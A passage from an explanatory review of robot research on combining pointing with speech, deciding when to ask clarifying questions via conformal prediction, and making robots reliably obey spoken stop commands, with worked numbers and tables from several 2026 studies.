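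This 93% can't be compared directly with the vision-language models' scores, because those models had no training on the particular test, while *RSC-GestureNet* learned from thousands of examples of the same eight signals. Such training is largely the advantage of a fixed code, since with a short list of signals, engineers can collect enough examples of each one and decide in advance which mistakes are worst.

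The disadvantage is that the recogniser has no output for anything else. If a driver gets out of a stopped car and waves both arms, the recogniser can only output the nearest police signal, output "no signal" or return no result. It also can't determine whether the person is a police officer or which of several cars the signal is for. One of the gestures that Bossen and colleagues filmed meant that the viewer's car should stop and other cars should pass. Robotaxis have all of these problems when they meet officers directing traffic, and household robots also have to deal with gestures that people invent themselves.

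Gesture codes can also contradict each other. A closed fist meant "no command" for the people guiding Spot, but in *SafeGesture*'s answer key, a closed fist beside a factory robot means halt at once. Each meaning is easy to learn, but someone who uses both machines could well make the wrong sign in a hurry.

### Pointing and speech together

Even without a code, a robot can narrow down what a gesture means by combining it with speech. The idea goes back to "Put-That-There". *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) explains that this early system used pointing to work out what words like "there" referred to. Speech and gesture can each clarify the other. "The cup" could mean any of three cups, and a finger could be pointing at a cup or at the jug behind it, but there may be only one cup near the line of the finger. In recordings of human conversation, *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different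 Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) found that gestures improved a model's guesses about what a speaker meant specifically when it was least certain from the words alone.

The robot in *GIVE* did much better when it was shown where people were pointing. In 30 trials with a peach, a mango and a carrot, the unmodified vision-language-action model moved toward the right object 14 times. It did so 26 times after the researchers drew a line on its camera image to show where the finger pointed and added a short written description of the gesture.

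Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, measured the two cues separately and together. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the instruction, lists the objects or places in the picture that could fit, and scores each one. A separate calculation scores how well each one fits the direction of the hand. People line up a fingertip with the target by eye, so the finger itself points slightly to one side, and they misjudge direction by about 2.5 degrees, or roughly 9 cm at a distance of two metres. The calculation allows for both effects.

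The robot then multiplies the two scores. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone says "Put the pan somewhere cool, over there" and points toward the hob.

| Place | Fit with pointing | Fit with words | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Counter beside it | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Sink | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 9% |

Pointing alone would have sent the pan to the lit burner. With both cues, the counter is the clear favourite.

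In 100 real scenes, this method found the right target 83% of the time, compared with 51% for pointing alone and 46% for words alone. Many of the scenes had ambiguous words, ambiguous pointing or both, so the gain in everyday use may be smaller. A much simpler measure of pointing, the distance from the line of the finger, still gave 76%, so most of the gain came from using both cues and not from the detailed model of pointing.

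Lu and colleagues also ran eight tasks three times each on a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot found a workable plan for the right target in 20 of 24 attempts, compared with 11 using words alone and 10 using pointing alone. When allowed to ask one yes-or-no question, it succeeded in 22. It asked when the expected benefit of an answer was greater than the penalty for asking. In one case, two bottles had probabilities of 54% and 41%, so a question to distinguish them was worth a short delay.

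*GIVE* interprets a gesture only after the hand has held still for a second. *MIGU* requires the fingertip to move slowly across at least three images, so it might not register a hurried jab toward the burner. The robot would then have only the words, which on their own were right less than half the time in the 100 scenes.

### When the hand and the words disagree

Multiplying scores also settles conflicts, though not always correctly. In one of the *MIGU* tasks, a person showed the robot where to put a cup it was holding. The direction of the hand suggested the floor or somewhere near a rubbish bin, but the vision-language model favoured a table. The robot correctly chose the table. If the person had wanted the cup near the bin, the same method could have overruled an accurate gesture. The robot also can't choose a place that the vision-language model hasn't listed, however clearly someone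 points at it.

This was a single case that arose from imprecise pointing. Lu and colleagues didn't test what happens when somebody says one thing and points at another, but their formula can be used to estimate the result. Suppose a person says "the left burner" and points to the right one. If the left burner is 90% likely based on the words and 10% likely based on the gesture, the combined result is 50% for each burner, and the robot should ask. If the vision-language model is overconfident and gives the left burner 99% based on the words, the combined result is 92% for the left burner, and the robot would probably go ahead without asking. Lu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't check how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

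Neither speech nor gesture should always take priority. With Spot, gestures caused fewer left-right mistakes than speech, but only when people walked along with the robot. The formula also assumes that mistakes in the two cues are unrelated. If someone confuses the robot's left with their own, and both says and points "left", the robot becomes more confident in the wrong burner.

An older robot, described in *Multi-Modal Human-Machine Communication for Instructing Robot Grasping Tasks*, simply expressed confusion and asked for a new instruction if the information it had gathered was completely contradictory. Asking again is sensible when a robot is choosing which bolt to pick up, but not when someone is shouting at a moving arm.

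A robot can decide whether to stop without settling which cue is right. Suppose the speech recogniser outputs "keep going" and the robot estimates a 1% chance of a real stop command, but the person is also holding up a palm. The earlier tenfold weight for a raised palm increases that chance to about 9%. The words are still much more likely to be right, but a robot carrying a hot pan should halt because 9% is well above its threshold of 1.7%, while a robot supporting a patient should ask.

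## Robot experiments: unclear instructions and questions back

A robot can ask what someone meant only if its software detects that the instruction is unclear or impossible. A vision-language-action model has no obvious step for detecting this, since it outputs movements whether or not the instruction makes sense.

### Instructions that nobody could carry out

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight of these models impossible instructions in simulation. They reworded the instructions for 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, without changing the scenes. Some of the 1,413 altered instructions contradict themselves, and some name an object that isn't there. Others give an object the wrong location or demand something physically impossible. Each model also attempted the original tasks from the same starting positions, which showed whether it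 could do them at all.

A model that responded well would hold still, or at least stop pursuing the original task. Mostly, they carried on.

| Model | Original task completed, normal instruction | Original task completed, impossible instruction | Approach to the object, compared with the normal run | Reduction in movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 76.5% | 27.6% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 85.2% | 10.2% |
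| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 86.9% | 8.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 88.5% | 9.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 10.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 89.6% | 13.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 89.4% | 6.7% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 6.9% |

Self-contradictory instructions made almost no difference to π0.5, which completed the original task 93.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the instructions made sense.

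OpenVLA looks the most cautious mostly because it is clumsy. In the runs where it managed the normal task and then failed the impossible version, its gripper still covered an average of 69% of its usual approach to the object. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, meaning that the robot pursues the task and fails. In a table of success rates, this looks like a refusal, but a robot that reaches for a hot pan and fumbles it is clearly worse than one that stays put. The runs varied a lot, so the pattern doesn't describe every failure.

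They also tried adding a sentence that told the models to check the instruction and hold back if something was wrong. This cut π0-FAST's completion of impossible instructions by 20.8 percentage points, but it cut completion of normal ones by 38.8. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The warning seems to have disrupted these two models generally rather than making them selective. It didn't consistently change how any of the eight models moved.

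The test is a little harsh. The models could object only by not moving, and a person asked for a cup that isn't there might also bring the nearest thing, though they would usually say that the cup was missing.

### Following the words or the habit

One explanation is that the models repeat what they practised. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, again in simulation, by recording where the gripper first closed. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five models almost always went to where it had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

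The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the new name by going to where that object had been in training, so they partly treat an object's name as a location.

π0.5 had not lost track of the moved object. Inside the network, the object's name was still linked to the right part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the movement, using a stricter count under which the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. With the route through the picture blocked, it never did. With the direct route from words to movement blocked, it did so 64 times. The direct route was pulling the arm back to the old place.

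In familiar scenes, the arm still reached the object 199 times out of 200 with that direct route blocked. This fits what Li and colleagues found when they blocked the same kind of connection in their experiments with "not". When a habit and an instruction call for the same action, an observer can't tell which one the robot is following. The two are likely to conflict when an instruction is urgent, because someone who shouts about a pan usually wants it to go somewhere other than its normal place.

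Reliance on habit can be partly corrected without retraining. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the influence of the route through the picture and removed the influence of the direct route. In one set of tests, this raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its success rate on the ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

A robot can complete a task without doing it the way it was told to. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often models finished a simulated task and how often they also followed every detail of the instruction, such as which arm to use. After training on the benchmark's demonstrations, π0.5 finished 79.3% of the tasks but fully followed only 52.4% of the instructions. When told to carry an object past a divider by a given route, it always delivered the object but followed the whole instruction only 45.6%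 of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which chose from a menu of ready-made skills and had no training on these tasks, finished 28.9% of the tasks and fully followed 17.6% of the instructions.

### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

Since the model that moves the arm gives no reliable warning, designers can put the decision to ask in a separate layer. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point. A language model proposes several actions, and a statistical method called conformal prediction determines which of them remain plausible enough to matter. It works as follows:

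1. Designers collect example instructions and scenes, and people label the right action for each. These are the calibration examples.
2. The language model gives every candidate action a probability. An example's score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. Designers choose an acceptable error rate, ε. With N examples, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
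4. When a new instruction arrives, the robot keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one candidate remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers have 19 calibration examples and accept an error rate of 15%. The cutoff is then the 17th score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.28. Someone says "Put the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with two bowls.

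| Candidate action | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic bowl into the microwave | 0.52 | Yes |
| Steel bowl into the microwave | 0.34 | Yes |
| Ceramic bowl into the oven | 0.09 | No |
| Leave both bowls | 0.05 | No |

Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the ceramic bowl" and the first probability had been 0.90, the robot would have acted without asking.

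The error rate the designers accept affects how often the robot asks. If they accept 25%, they use the 15th score instead. If that score is, say, 0.55, the cut-off is 0.45, and the robot microwaves the ceramic bowl without asking. If they accept only 5%, they use the 19th score, perhaps 0.93. The cut-off then falls to 0.07, and the robot asks about three options.

This method is attractive because the model's probabilities needn't be accurate. A poor model that often gave the right action a low probability in the examples gets a lower cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

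The method estimates what the person meant, but not whether doing it is a good idea. Asking "the ceramic bowl or the steel one?" implies that the robot would microwave steel, which is the problem Jackson and Williams warned about. The robot therefore has to run a safety check before it asks.

### What the guarantee covers

With an accepted error rate of 15%, the right action is mathematically guaranteed to be among those the robot keeps at least 85% of the time. This does not guarantee that the robot will succeed 85% of the time. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that KnowNo assumes the robot can execute whatever plan it settles on. According to *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), KnowNo also assumes that people answer its questions correctly. If the robot had to ask every time, people answered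 correctly 95% of the time and the arm succeeded 90% of the time, overall success could be as low as 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 73%.

The 85% is also an average over commands and the calibration examples the designers happened to collect. With only 19 examples, the true figure for a particular robot could easily be 77% or 93%, but more examples narrow that range.

The most important condition here is that new commands must come from the same source as the calibration examples, and commands given under stress may well not. If designers collect their examples from calm people typing or speaking in a lab, the robot's first real emergency will bring shorter sentences, more mistakes in the transcript, and people who say "left" when they mean right. Because the 17th score measures how wrong the model was about calm commands, it gives no limit on how wrong the model will be about shouted ones.

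Such a failure may not prompt the robot to ask a question. Suppose the robot is lifting the steel bowl, someone shouts "Not that one!" and the recogniser outputs "Now that one". The language model might give continuing with the steel bowl a score of 0.93. If only that action passes the cut-off, the robot carries on without asking. If stopping isn't among the candidate actions, the set can't include the right action at any cut-off.

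Adding a few shouted commands to the examples would satisfy the condition, but the robot could still fail often on urgent commands. If one command in ten is urgent, both in the examples and in use, the robot could keep the right action for 90% of calm commands and only 40% of urgent ones and still average 85%. A better approach is to calibrate urgent commands separately, with a stricter error rate. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 urgent examples, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Actors could supply the examples if acted urgency is close enough to real urgency. The robot would also need to recognise which commands are urgent. None of the trials described here used stressed speakers, so it is not known how badly the guarantee would fail.

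### Unclear, or beyond the robot's ability

Asking a person to choose between two actions is of little use if the robot can do neither. Yuan and colleagues therefore check the options against what the arm can do. Their system generates ten possible movements and uses a world model, a network trained to predict the next camera images, to work out how each would end. A vision-language model describes the endings in words and estimates which one fits the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".

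The robot's next step depends on which options remain after conformal prediction. If a single movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks for clarification. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from what the person did.

They made two changes to the scoring. A task needs two or three such decisions, and if each independently had an 85% chance of including the right option, two in a row would have only 72%. So they score each calibration example by its worst moment, which makes the guarantee cover the whole task. They also have the model consider what the speaker might have meant before it looks at the options:

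P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction).

For example, if someone asks for a block to be put in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", all ten movements might happen to end at the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model gives that hole a probability of nearly 100%. If it first assigns a 10% chance to the speaker being left-handed (an invented figure), that 10% goes to "none of the above", which gives the robot a reason to check.

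In trials on a real arm, the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, marked clean and dirty. Half of the 40 instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". The accepted error rate was 15%, based on 80 calibration examples. These are the results for the 20 ambiguous instructions:

| System | Right result | Rightly called for help | Wrong action | Needless call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
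| Earlier version, no calibration | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| With calibration and questions | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, after learning from people | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The arm's basic controller, which chose movements from the images alone, got 7 right. The most useful result is the fall in wrong actions from 8 to 2, which is larger than the gain in successes. On the 20 clear instructions, the version with questions got 17 right and the earlier version 16, so the improvement was mostly on the unclear ones, as it should be. After learning, the robot succeeded more often, but it also made 4 wrong moves instead of 2 and no longer called for help. With 20 trials, the two extra wrong moves could be chance.

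Yuan and colleagues drew their test instructions from the same list as their calibration instructions. The condition that the guarantee requires therefore held almost by design, and the trials can't show how the robot would handle unfamiliar wording.

### Choosing the question

Once a robot has decided to ask, it needs a question that people can answer. Terashima and colleagues choose one by information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If N objects are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so four cups give 2 bits. The gain from asking about an attribute is

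IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a),

where H(C) is the uncertainty now and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty left after the answer. When two attributes tie, the robot asks about the one people find easier to recall. To find out which that is, the researchers had 1,200 people look at pictures of everyday objects, close the picture and rank the attributes from memory.

In this invented example, somebody says "Bring me my cup" and there are four cups on the shelf. The ease rankings are the survey's figures for cups (lower is easier).

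| Attribute | Values on the four cups | Information gain | Ease ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red, red, blue, white | 1.5 bits | 1.45 |
| Picture | cat, boat, star, tree | 2 bits | 2.03 |
| Writing | four different names | 2 bits | 2.60 |
| Material | ceramic, ceramic, ceramic, plastic | 0.81 bits | 3.19 |
| Size | all the same | 0 bits | 4.51 |

If the robot asks about colour, half the time the answer is "red", which leaves two cups and 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the question gains 1.5 bits. Either the picture or the writing would identify the cup completely. Pictures are easier to recall, so the robot asks, "Which cup would you like: the one with the cat, the boat, the star or the tree?"

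Colour is the easiest attribute, but it isn't chosen because ease only breaks ties. That may be the wrong choice. Suppose people recall the colour of their cup correctly 98% of the time and the picture 80% of the time (these figures are also invented). A robot that asks only about the picture finds the right cup 80% of the time. A robot that asks about colour first, and about the picture only if the answer is "red", finds it 88% of the time and asks an average of 1.5 questions. Whether the eight-point gain justifies an average of half a question more depends on what happens if the robot brings the wrong cup.

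Terashima and colleagues tested their method on a crowdsourcing site with photographs of 120 scenes. With the method's questions, a vision-language model identified the right object 88.5% of the time after one question and answer. Accuracy was 79.4% when the same model wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when it had to pick one attribute itself. People found the method's questions easiest to answer, giving them an average rank of 1.36 out of 3, compared with 2.67 for the freely written questions.

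It isn't clear how much the survey contributed, because no version used information gain alone. Some of the improvement may come from listing the options. In one example, the model that picked its own attribute asked "Which color book would you like?", while the new method offered red, orange or white. The researchers also chose scenes where one good question could resolve the ambiguity. They left out objects that the software failed to detect, but a robot in a real kitchen will sometimes miss the right cup and not offer it as an option.

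### Using what the robot knows about a person

A robot may be able to guess what someone wants from their past behaviour. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that learns by watching which jobs a person does alone and which they give to the robot. It rates each job on 15 demands, such as overhead reaching, bending and strength, and fits a simple statistical model to the past week's ratings. Someone who lifts light things but always asks for help with heavy ones never has to tell the robot about this pattern.

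When a request is unclear, a vision-language model lists up to ten ways to help. Each gets a score for how well it fits the situation and another for how well it fits the person, and the robot multiplies the two. For the request "help me with the laundry", fetching the detergent might score 0.8 for the situation and 0.3 for the person, or 0.24 overall. Picking up a sock from the floor might score 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.54 overall, so the robot offers to pick up the sock.

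The researchers tested that request with videos of three imagined users: one who had avoided reaching up, one who had avoided bending down and one who had avoided lifting heavy things. At least one of the top two suggestions was useful and suited the person in 9, 10 and 10 of the ten trials for each user. Without the personal score, both suggestions failed to match the person's need in 7 of 10 trials for the user who avoided reaching and 6 of 10 for the one who avoided lifting.

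These users were unusually easy to learn from, because the researchers gave each a single clear preference and judged the suggestions themselves. With *PARAssist*, the robot still needs an answer from the user, but it asks "Do you want me to pick up the sock?" instead of "What would you like?", so one word is enough.

Personal history could also mislead the robot in an emergency. Someone who always carries hot pans herself would seem not to want help with them. If she burns her hand and shouts "Help me!", the personal score would count against taking the pan from her, even though that is the help she needs. The robot would also have no personal history for a visitor.

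### What a question costs

In the cup trials, the robot took 6 fewer wrong actions per 20 ambiguous instructions. I assume it asked one question per instruction and that each question took ten seconds. For each mistake avoided, the person would then spend about half a minute on three questions, and the robot would also call for human help nearly once. That is too much effort to keep a cup out of the wrong bin if moving it takes five seconds, but well worth it to keep a steel bowl out of a microwave.

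Questions about clear instructions bring no such benefit, and badly chosen scores make robots ask many of them. When Yuan and colleagues had the model reason step by step before estimating its probabilities, it overestimated ambiguity, and in some tests the robot asked a question nearly every time.

They also measured human effort as the share of a task's time steps in which a person intervened. On the cup task, this was 6% for their robot, 10% for a robot whose supervisor watched and took over at will, and 16% for one that called for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. But they counted a question as a single time step, on the grounds that talking is easier than steering an arm. This leaves out most of the time it takes to hear a question, think and reply.

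The robot's processing can take longer than the conversation. *PARAssist* took 56 to 76 seconds on average to generate suggestions. With the model set to reason less, this fell to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of trials with a suitable suggestion dropped from 29 to 25 out of 30. A half-minute delay is tolerable for laundry, but even 20 seconds is too long when a pan is moving.

Annoyance is harder to measure. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet run a study with users, and the ease rankings from Terashima and colleagues come from people who answered questions about photographs but did not use a robot over time. Someone who lives with a robot might accept its first question about cups but resent the fiftieth. People who stop listening to the questions will answer them less carefully, and the success rates above depend on those answers.

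## Robot experiments: spoken stops and interruptions

A robot that asks which bowl to use can stand still until someone answers, but a stop command comes while the robot is moving, when many robots don't process speech.

### Why a moving robot may not be listening

Many robots divide the work between a planner, usually a large vision-language model that chooses the next step, and a movement policy, a network such as π0.5 that turns the step into motion. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as turn-based, meaning that the planner starts a movement, waits for it to finish and only then reasons again. The policy receives new camera images in the meantime, so it may adjust to a pan that slides, but it can't reconsider whether to move the pan. If someone shouts "stop" two seconds into an eight-second movement, the planner won't process the word for another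 six seconds. Calling the planner more often would shorten the wait, but each decision took 4.3 seconds on average on the team's real robot.

Some robots accept a correction but finish their current action before applying it. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier system, Hi Robot, applied a new instruction only after completing its current small step. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same system as rerunning its planner immediately. Both accounts can be true, because a new plan doesn't by itself halt a movement that has begun. *ExpressMM*'s own planner replaces the remaining actions whenever a new instruction arrives. That works well for "bring the other screwdriver", but for "stop" it matters whether the remaining actions include the one already under way.

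Queues cause a similar delay. Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters built a robot arm that adds each recognised command to a queue and carries them out in order (*Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands*, 2023). They gave "stop" a separate high-priority channel so that it could skip the queue.

### Why the movement policy may not obey

Passing the word straight to the movement policy doesn't solve the problem either. *DeRail* (2026) trained a policy further on the instruction "remain still" and then switched to that instruction mid-task. The policy often kept moving, and it tended to continue toward an object when the camera showed the gripper close to it. In the training recordings, a gripper that close nearly always goes on to grasp, so the policy follows the camera image over the instruction.

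Switching tasks also gets harder as the movement progresses. In one simulated test, π0.5 completed the new task 90.0% of the time if the instruction changed after 10 time steps, but 34.4% of the time if it changed after 25. The researchers had deleted all movements left over from the old instruction, so these can't explain the drop.

They improved these results by asking the policy what it would do under the old instruction and pushing the movement away from that answer. In simplified form:

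corrected movement = new + w × (new − old).

In a harder simulated test, the full method raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. But it is better suited to redirecting an arm than to halting one. Suppose the gripper would move 3 cm toward the pan under the old instruction and 2 cm under the new one (invented numbers). The method subtracts w times the 1 cm difference from the new movement, so the gripper moves 1 cm at w = 1, stands still only if w is exactly 2, and backs away at w = 3. In some situations, the policy also produced nearly identical movements for both instructions, so there was almost no difference to amplify.

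Deleting the instruction doesn't reliably stop a robot either. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), six trained policies completed tasks in 2.5% to 94.0% of runs when the instruction was empty. Blocking their motor commands when the instruction was empty kept the robot from starting, but any text, even "xxx", lifted the block. A dependable stop therefore has to be outside the policy and act on its motor commands.

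### A second model that keeps listening

Liu and colleagues ran two copies of the same model on a Fourier GR2 humanoid robot. One directs the current movement while the other processes new speech. The second copy can answer a question without disturbing the arm, take over with a new task, or output a "halt" marker, which ends the first copy's movement loop and sends a stop command to the robot. To teach the model when to use the marker, the researchers inserted "Stop!" at random points in recordings of ordinary tasks. In their test, the original model never responded correctly to a stop request, while the trained model always did.

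They then ran 30 trials of each kind of interruption on the robot. It halted in all 30 emergency stops and fell silent in all 30 trials where someone interrupted its speech. It switched tasks in 28 of the 30 trials where someone gave it a new instruction. In the other two, the model treated the instruction as conversation and replied without switching. The same mistake could be dangerous with an indirect warning. If someone shouts "That's hot!", the second copy might only reply that it is hot while the first keeps moving the pan.

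The robot took an average of 2.26 seconds to reply to a question, but Liu and colleagues don't report how long it took to halt. To be safe, the robot retraces its recent movements to its starting pose before switching tasks, but in a kitchen this could bring a pan back through a space that a child has since entered.

In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let people redirect or stop a robot partway through a task. Their software keeps a record of finished and unfinished work, which should help the robot decide what to do after it stops. A Unitree G1 humanoid running the software passed 92% of single-ability trials and 63.3% of complete-task trials. They do not claim a guaranteed response time.

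### A detector for one word

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that brings objects to people with limited use of their own arms. The arm moves toward the user's body, and the user often can't push it away. A small detector on a laptop listens continuously for "stop" and "pause". When it detects either word, it sends a halt directly to the arm's controller, without needing a wake phrase, a language model or a network connection. All other requests need the wake phrase, go to an online language model and must pass five rule-based checks before the arm moves.

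The arm halted after all 20 stop commands, with a median of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last joint movement. The system completed only 16 of 20 deliveries and handled 55 of 60 spoken requests correctly, but the stop doesn't depend on either task.

By comparison, Sangchai and colleagues measured an average stop delay of 1.41 seconds, even though "STOP" bypasses the planner on their arm too. Their speech recogniser is the likely reason. The software sends audio to a general-purpose transcription service, then checks repeatedly for a result. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different arms and may have started timing at different points, but it suggests that bypassing the planner removes only part of the delay.

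Xiao and Cossovich do not report how many false stops occurred. A very sensitive detector could score 20 out of 20 while still halting the arm whenever someone says "stop at the sink".

The detector also recognizes only two words, so it would miss "No, not that one". A robot could use the detector to respond quickly to "stop" and a language model to catch less direct warnings a second or two later.

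### Small programs that wake the planner

In *Tripwire*, a short program monitors each movement while the planner is inactive. The planner writes this program, called a tripwire, when it starts the movement, and the program defines what should interrupt it. The tripwire runs alongside the policy. It can query a small vision-language model for the nearest person's location, combine the answer with depth camera readings, and compare the result with earlier checks to see whether the person is approaching. If the condition for interrupting is met, the software halts the arm, then gives the planner the reason. The planner can wait, back away or resume, and it rewrites the tripwire to match. The arm also halts if the tripwire crashes or runs too long.

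Most of the time saved comes from the order of these steps. On the real robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average, and the arm stood still for the 4.3 seconds the planner took to compute the next action.

Chen and colleagues tested tripwires in 168 simulated kitchen scenes. A simulated person blocked the robot's way, moved objects, opened or closed things, or worked nearby, and any contact with the person counted as failure. The strongest policy completed 61.9% of tasks without the person present and 20.8% with the person present. Adding a planner helped, and adding tripwires helped more.

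| Setup, with the strongest policy | Task completed without contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based planner | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Tripwire written once and never changed | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Tripwire rewritten as needed | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still if the person is within 0.6 m | 16.1% | 86.0% |

(The last column covers the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve with nobody else there.)

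The fixed rule was the safest, mostly because the robot spent so much time standing still. With rewritten tripwires, the robot was almost as safe and completed more than twice as many tasks. However, the simulation paused whenever a model was computing, so these figures leave out the delays that matter most for stopping.

The trials on a real arm had no such pauses. The arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person blocked its path or took the object away for a while. With tripwires it succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the turn-based planner and 1 for the policy alone. The person was always one of the researchers, who knew how the robot worked and may have moved in ways that made detection easier.

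The tripwires in these trials used cameras, not microphones, so nobody said "stop." A designer could add a spoken stop as another trigger, and the cameras would still be useful when people react without speaking.

### What a perfect score can hide

Thirty successful stops in a row sound like proof that a stop works. But suppose that the robot actually misses a fraction f of all stops. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

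f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Test | Result | Compatible with a failure rate of up to |
|---|---|---|
| VITA-E: robot halts | 30 of 30 | 9.5% |
| VoiceGuard: arm halts | 20 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Telkes and colleagues: "stop execution" recognised in noise | 10 of 10 | 25.9% |
| Sangchai and colleagues: "Stop" recognised | 3 of 3 | 63.2% |

At a failure rate of 9.5%, a robot told to "stop" twice a day would miss the command about once every five days. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995. A trial can take less than a minute, so the 299 trials would take about a day.

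These limits apply only to stops like those in the trials, and the speakers were few and probably calm. Telkes and colleagues used one person, a non-native English speaker, with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. Sangchai and colleagues had three people say "Stop" once each. VoiceGuard's testers were members of the lab. None of the four tests includes results for shouted or frightened speech, which recognisers handle worse. The true failure rate in an emergency could therefore be higher than the limits in the table without contradicting these results.

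Having thirty people shout "stop" once each would test a detector better than having one person say it thirty times, because voices vary more between people than one person's calm voice varies between repetitions. Even a much larger test would justify using a spoken stop only in addition to a machine's certified stop functions.

### From the word to the halt

Even a stop that never fails can come too late. If the robot moves at speed v, the brakes start to act t seconds after the end of the word, and the braking deceleration is a, it travels

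d = vt + v²/2a.

The table below gives this distance for three delays. The first two were measured for VoiceGuard and for Sangchai and colleagues' arm. The third is the time the planner in *Tripwire* takes to make one decision, and its distances show how far the robot would travel if it began braking only after the planner had finished. The two speeds and the deceleration of 2 m/s² are assumed. Braking accounts for 1.6 cm of each distance at the lower speed and 25 cm at the higher one.

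| Delay | At 0.25 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 s (detector on the device) | 7 cm | 46 cm |
| 1.41 s (general speech recogniser) | 37 cm | 166 cm |
| 4.3 s (waiting for the planner) | 109 cm | 455 cm |

The 0.21 seconds already includes the time VoiceGuard's small arm takes to brake, so the first row is slightly too high for that robot. The bottom right figure applies only to a robot on wheels, because an arm fixed to a worktop would finish its movement before the stop took effect.

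These delays also start only at the end of the word. If "stop" takes 0.4 seconds to say, the robot travels another 10 cm at 0.25 m/s or 40 cm at 1 m/s. If a child is standing half a metre from the pan, even the fastest system stops too late at 1 m/s, after 86 cm. At 0.25 m/s, the arm with the slow recogniser stops after 47 cm, just short of the child. Moving slowly near people can therefore shorten the stopping distance more than a better recogniser does, though the task takes longer.

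A robot can get some of this benefit by slowing down before it has recognised the words. If a robot moving at 1 m/s with the slow recogniser drops to 0.25 m/s when it detects a raised voice, 0.2 seconds after the word ends, it travels about 66 cm after the word instead of 166 cm. Loudness is a poor sign of distress, as the BERSt recordings showed, but a false alarm would delay the robot by only a few seconds.

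Harder braking also shortens the stopping distance, but it could spill whatever is in the pan. With a gentler deceleration of 0.5 m/s², braking from 1 m/s takes a metre. A robot carrying hot liquid has to move slowly so it can stop both quickly and gently.

### How language models weigh an overheard "stop"

If no detector reacts to the word, a language model must decide how to respond to a transcript that contains it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated this decision for a household robot, without using a physical one. They gave four vision-language models a generated picture of a home, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript that included an overheard phrase. The models then chose from 25 actions.

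| Overheard phrase | Robot halted |
|---|---|
| "robot must stop immediately" | 33.9% |
| "stop immediately" | 23.9% |
| "emergency stop" | 19.6% |
| "stop" | 10.4% |
| "please stop i am scared" | 7.8% |
| "small child approaching workspace" | 2.0% |

These rates combine all the models and conditions. Overall, the models halted more often for a formal order than for an expression of fear. A human bystander would probably take "please stop, I am scared" at least as seriously as "robot must stop immediately", and a frightened person is much more likely to say the first. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash halted for the frightened sentence in up to 97.9% of cases.

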